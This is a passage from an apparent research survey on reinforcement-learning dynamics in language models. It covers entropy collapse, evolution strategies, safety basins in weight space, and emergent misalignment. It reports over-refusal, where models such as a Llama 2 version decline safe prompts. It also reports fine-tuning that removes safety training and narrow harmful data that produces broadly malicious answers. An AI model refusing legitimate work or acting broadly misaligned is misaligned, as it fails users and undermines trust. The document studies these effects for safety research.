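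Later work supports the covariance mechanism better than it supports the trade of entropy for performance. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods on models of two sizes. Covariance predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. But the methods' ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early on and still raised the larger model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 36% to 71%.

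Falling entropy can mean the model makes fewer errors, since Yu and colleagues found more entropy in wrong answers than in correct ones. It can also mean the model is losing correct methods. Every trained model they could assess spread its correct answers over a somewhat narrower range of strategies than before, keeping between 84% and almost 100% of the original range. They ran each method with only one random seed.

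In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off more directly by adding an entropy bonus only when entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended above that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Although all the training was on mathematics, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for coding to 0.63 for following instructions.

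Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than its final value. Models that kept more entropy during training generally scored higher. They could also learn a second task afterwards, on which GRPO-trained models did poorly.

Part of the collapse may come from rounding. Many training programs store the logarithms of token probabilities in a 16-bit format that rounds values near −10 to the nearest 0.0625. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this biases the ratio of new to old probability upwards. As a result, good tokens reach the upper clipping limit too early and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce entropy. In one setting where DAPO's entropy had collapsed, using more precise numbers made it rise instead. Some of the collapses reported earlier may therefore have been caused more by the software than by the algorithm.

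A collapsed model may be on a slope too gentle to follow, rather than stuck at a local optimum as researchers often describe it, because training has made some correct methods very rare. The softmax policies in "When do policies with few parameters have no bad local optima?" are on similarly gentle slopes.

The remedies can fail too. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the larger model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every answer failed, the answers in most updates all received the same reward. In landscape terms, the model fell off a cliff onto a plateau. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes another Clip-Cov run that did well early and later collapsed into very short answers.

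### Evolution strategies with billions of parameters

ES explores by changing the weights, so it might avoid some of these problems. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 perturbed copies of the model per update, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Each copy always chose its most likely token, so differences in score came only from the weights. In the task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

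| Model | Before training | Best of PPO and GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

The smallest model may be an example of the plateau. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 97% of groups of 30 answers contain no correct answer. ES scores each copy once on a whole batch of problems, and learns whenever the copies' scores differ.

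It is surprising that 30 copies are enough, because the cosine between the estimated and the true gradient would be about 0.00014 for 1.5 billion parameters, by the formula in "Do more parameters make local optima less of a problem?". An estimate that poor can work only if the return hardly changes in most directions. Ba and colleagues found evidence for this by resetting the smallest weight changes to zero after training. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had removed a large share of the changes.

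Other researchers soon questioned whether ES was better than GRPO and whether its random movement was safe for skills the model already had. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO slightly better in most comparisons, and much better for Llama 1B on Countdown (37.6% against 15.2%). They also tracked a Qwen model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, during training on Countdown. The score stayed stable with GRPO, but with ES it fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. By then the ES model had moved about 1,000 times as far from its original weights as the GRPO model had.

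Ba and colleagues reply that a model can move far without forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models but mostly kept their other skills. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples and tested forgetting with one model and one benchmark. Both findings could hold if ES does little harm with a larger training set and more when training continues long after the model has learned the task. We can't tell from these studies which condition matters, because the models, tasks and length of training all differed.

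ES may also preserve a wider range of correct answers. The next table gives Ba and colleagues' averages over six tasks for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 answers is correct.

| Training | One answer | Any of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO made the model more reliable but slightly reduced what it could solve when given many attempts. ES didn't improve every result. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score for single answers fell from 60.1% to 59.6%. These benchmarks measure capability, and none tests whether a model that has moved so far still refuses harmful requests.

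### Is a model that refuses everything like the resting robot?

The robot that had to cross a room learned to stand still when the penalty for collisions was heavy. A language model trained to avoid harm can similarly learn to refuse too much. Suppose 10% of a set of borderline requests are harmful. A refusal earns 0 points, an answer to a harmless request earns 1, and an answer to a harmful one loses 20 points. If a model treats all the requests alike, it loses an average of 1.1 points per request by answering, so it learns to refuse them all.

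The comparison weakens if the model can tell which requests are harmless. Becoming slightly more willing to answer those raises its return at once, whereas the robot had to lengthen its detour and accept a lower return before it could gain anything. Refusing everything is therefore not a local optimum for this model, but it can still be close to a plateau. If the model answers a harmless request once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain an answer to reward.

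Early assistants refused too much. In 2023 Paul Röttger and others published XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). One version of Llama 2 refused more than a third of them. The model seems to have failed to tell safe requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic's researchers had reported another cause in 2022. The people rating their assistant's replies to harmful requests had rewarded evasive answers. That fault was in the objective, so a better search would have found the same behaviour.

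Constrained training doesn't have to end in refusal. In 2023, Josef Dai and others used the Lagrangian method to train an assistant with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and raters judged the result more helpful and less harmful. But their starting model readily answered harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search can escape from a policy that already refuses nearly everything. In 2025, OpenAI described training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. Partial answers provide intermediate steps that training can reward, much as a graded penalty did for the robot.

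### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of open models. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse. The rate stayed low within a certain distance of the original weights and then rose abruptly. They call the low region the safety basin, which would be a plateau with a steep drop at its edge if height stood for safety instead of danger.

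This resembles neighbourhood width, with refusals in place of success at a task. Peng and colleagues' score, VISAGE, is the average safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate) of the perturbed models. It can distinguish models that perform similarly in an ordinary test. Before perturbation, four models each failed to refuse between one and 13 of 520 harmful requests, but their VISAGE scores differed. Peng and colleagues use the score to indicate how much safety a model could lose in later fine-tuning.

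A basin that is wide in random directions does not protect a model against every small change. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, so it can find a sharp drop in safety along one direction that random slices tend to miss.

Later work therefore looks at particular directions in weight space. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the region where the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold for perturbations of limited size. It uses the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training as a reference direction. Moving the weights along this direction preserved refusals, but moving them at right angles to it could quickly destroy refusals, so the method penalises perpendicular movement during fine-tuning. The penalty is needed because an objective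 that rewards only the new task does not favour staying in the basin.

### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This was supervised learning, with no reward to maximise, but training still selected one of many policies that fit the examples.

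In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with other kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice, and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Training a rank-1 adapter was enough. It alters a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers, so a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns requires learning only 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

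This suggests why a search might reach broad misalignment first. A policy that gives bad advice only about medicine has to behave differently depending on the subject, while a broadly harmful policy can shift its behavior the same way on every subject. Both policies fit the medical examples. But the adapter result shows only that a small change can produce broad misalignment. To show that the broad policy is easier to reach, researchers also have to train a narrow policy and compare the two.

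The effect may be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately and permanently, but much of this depended on the length of the responses. When the researchers equalised the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. If so, neither state lasts long once the training data change, so the models don't behave like a search caught at a deep local optimum.
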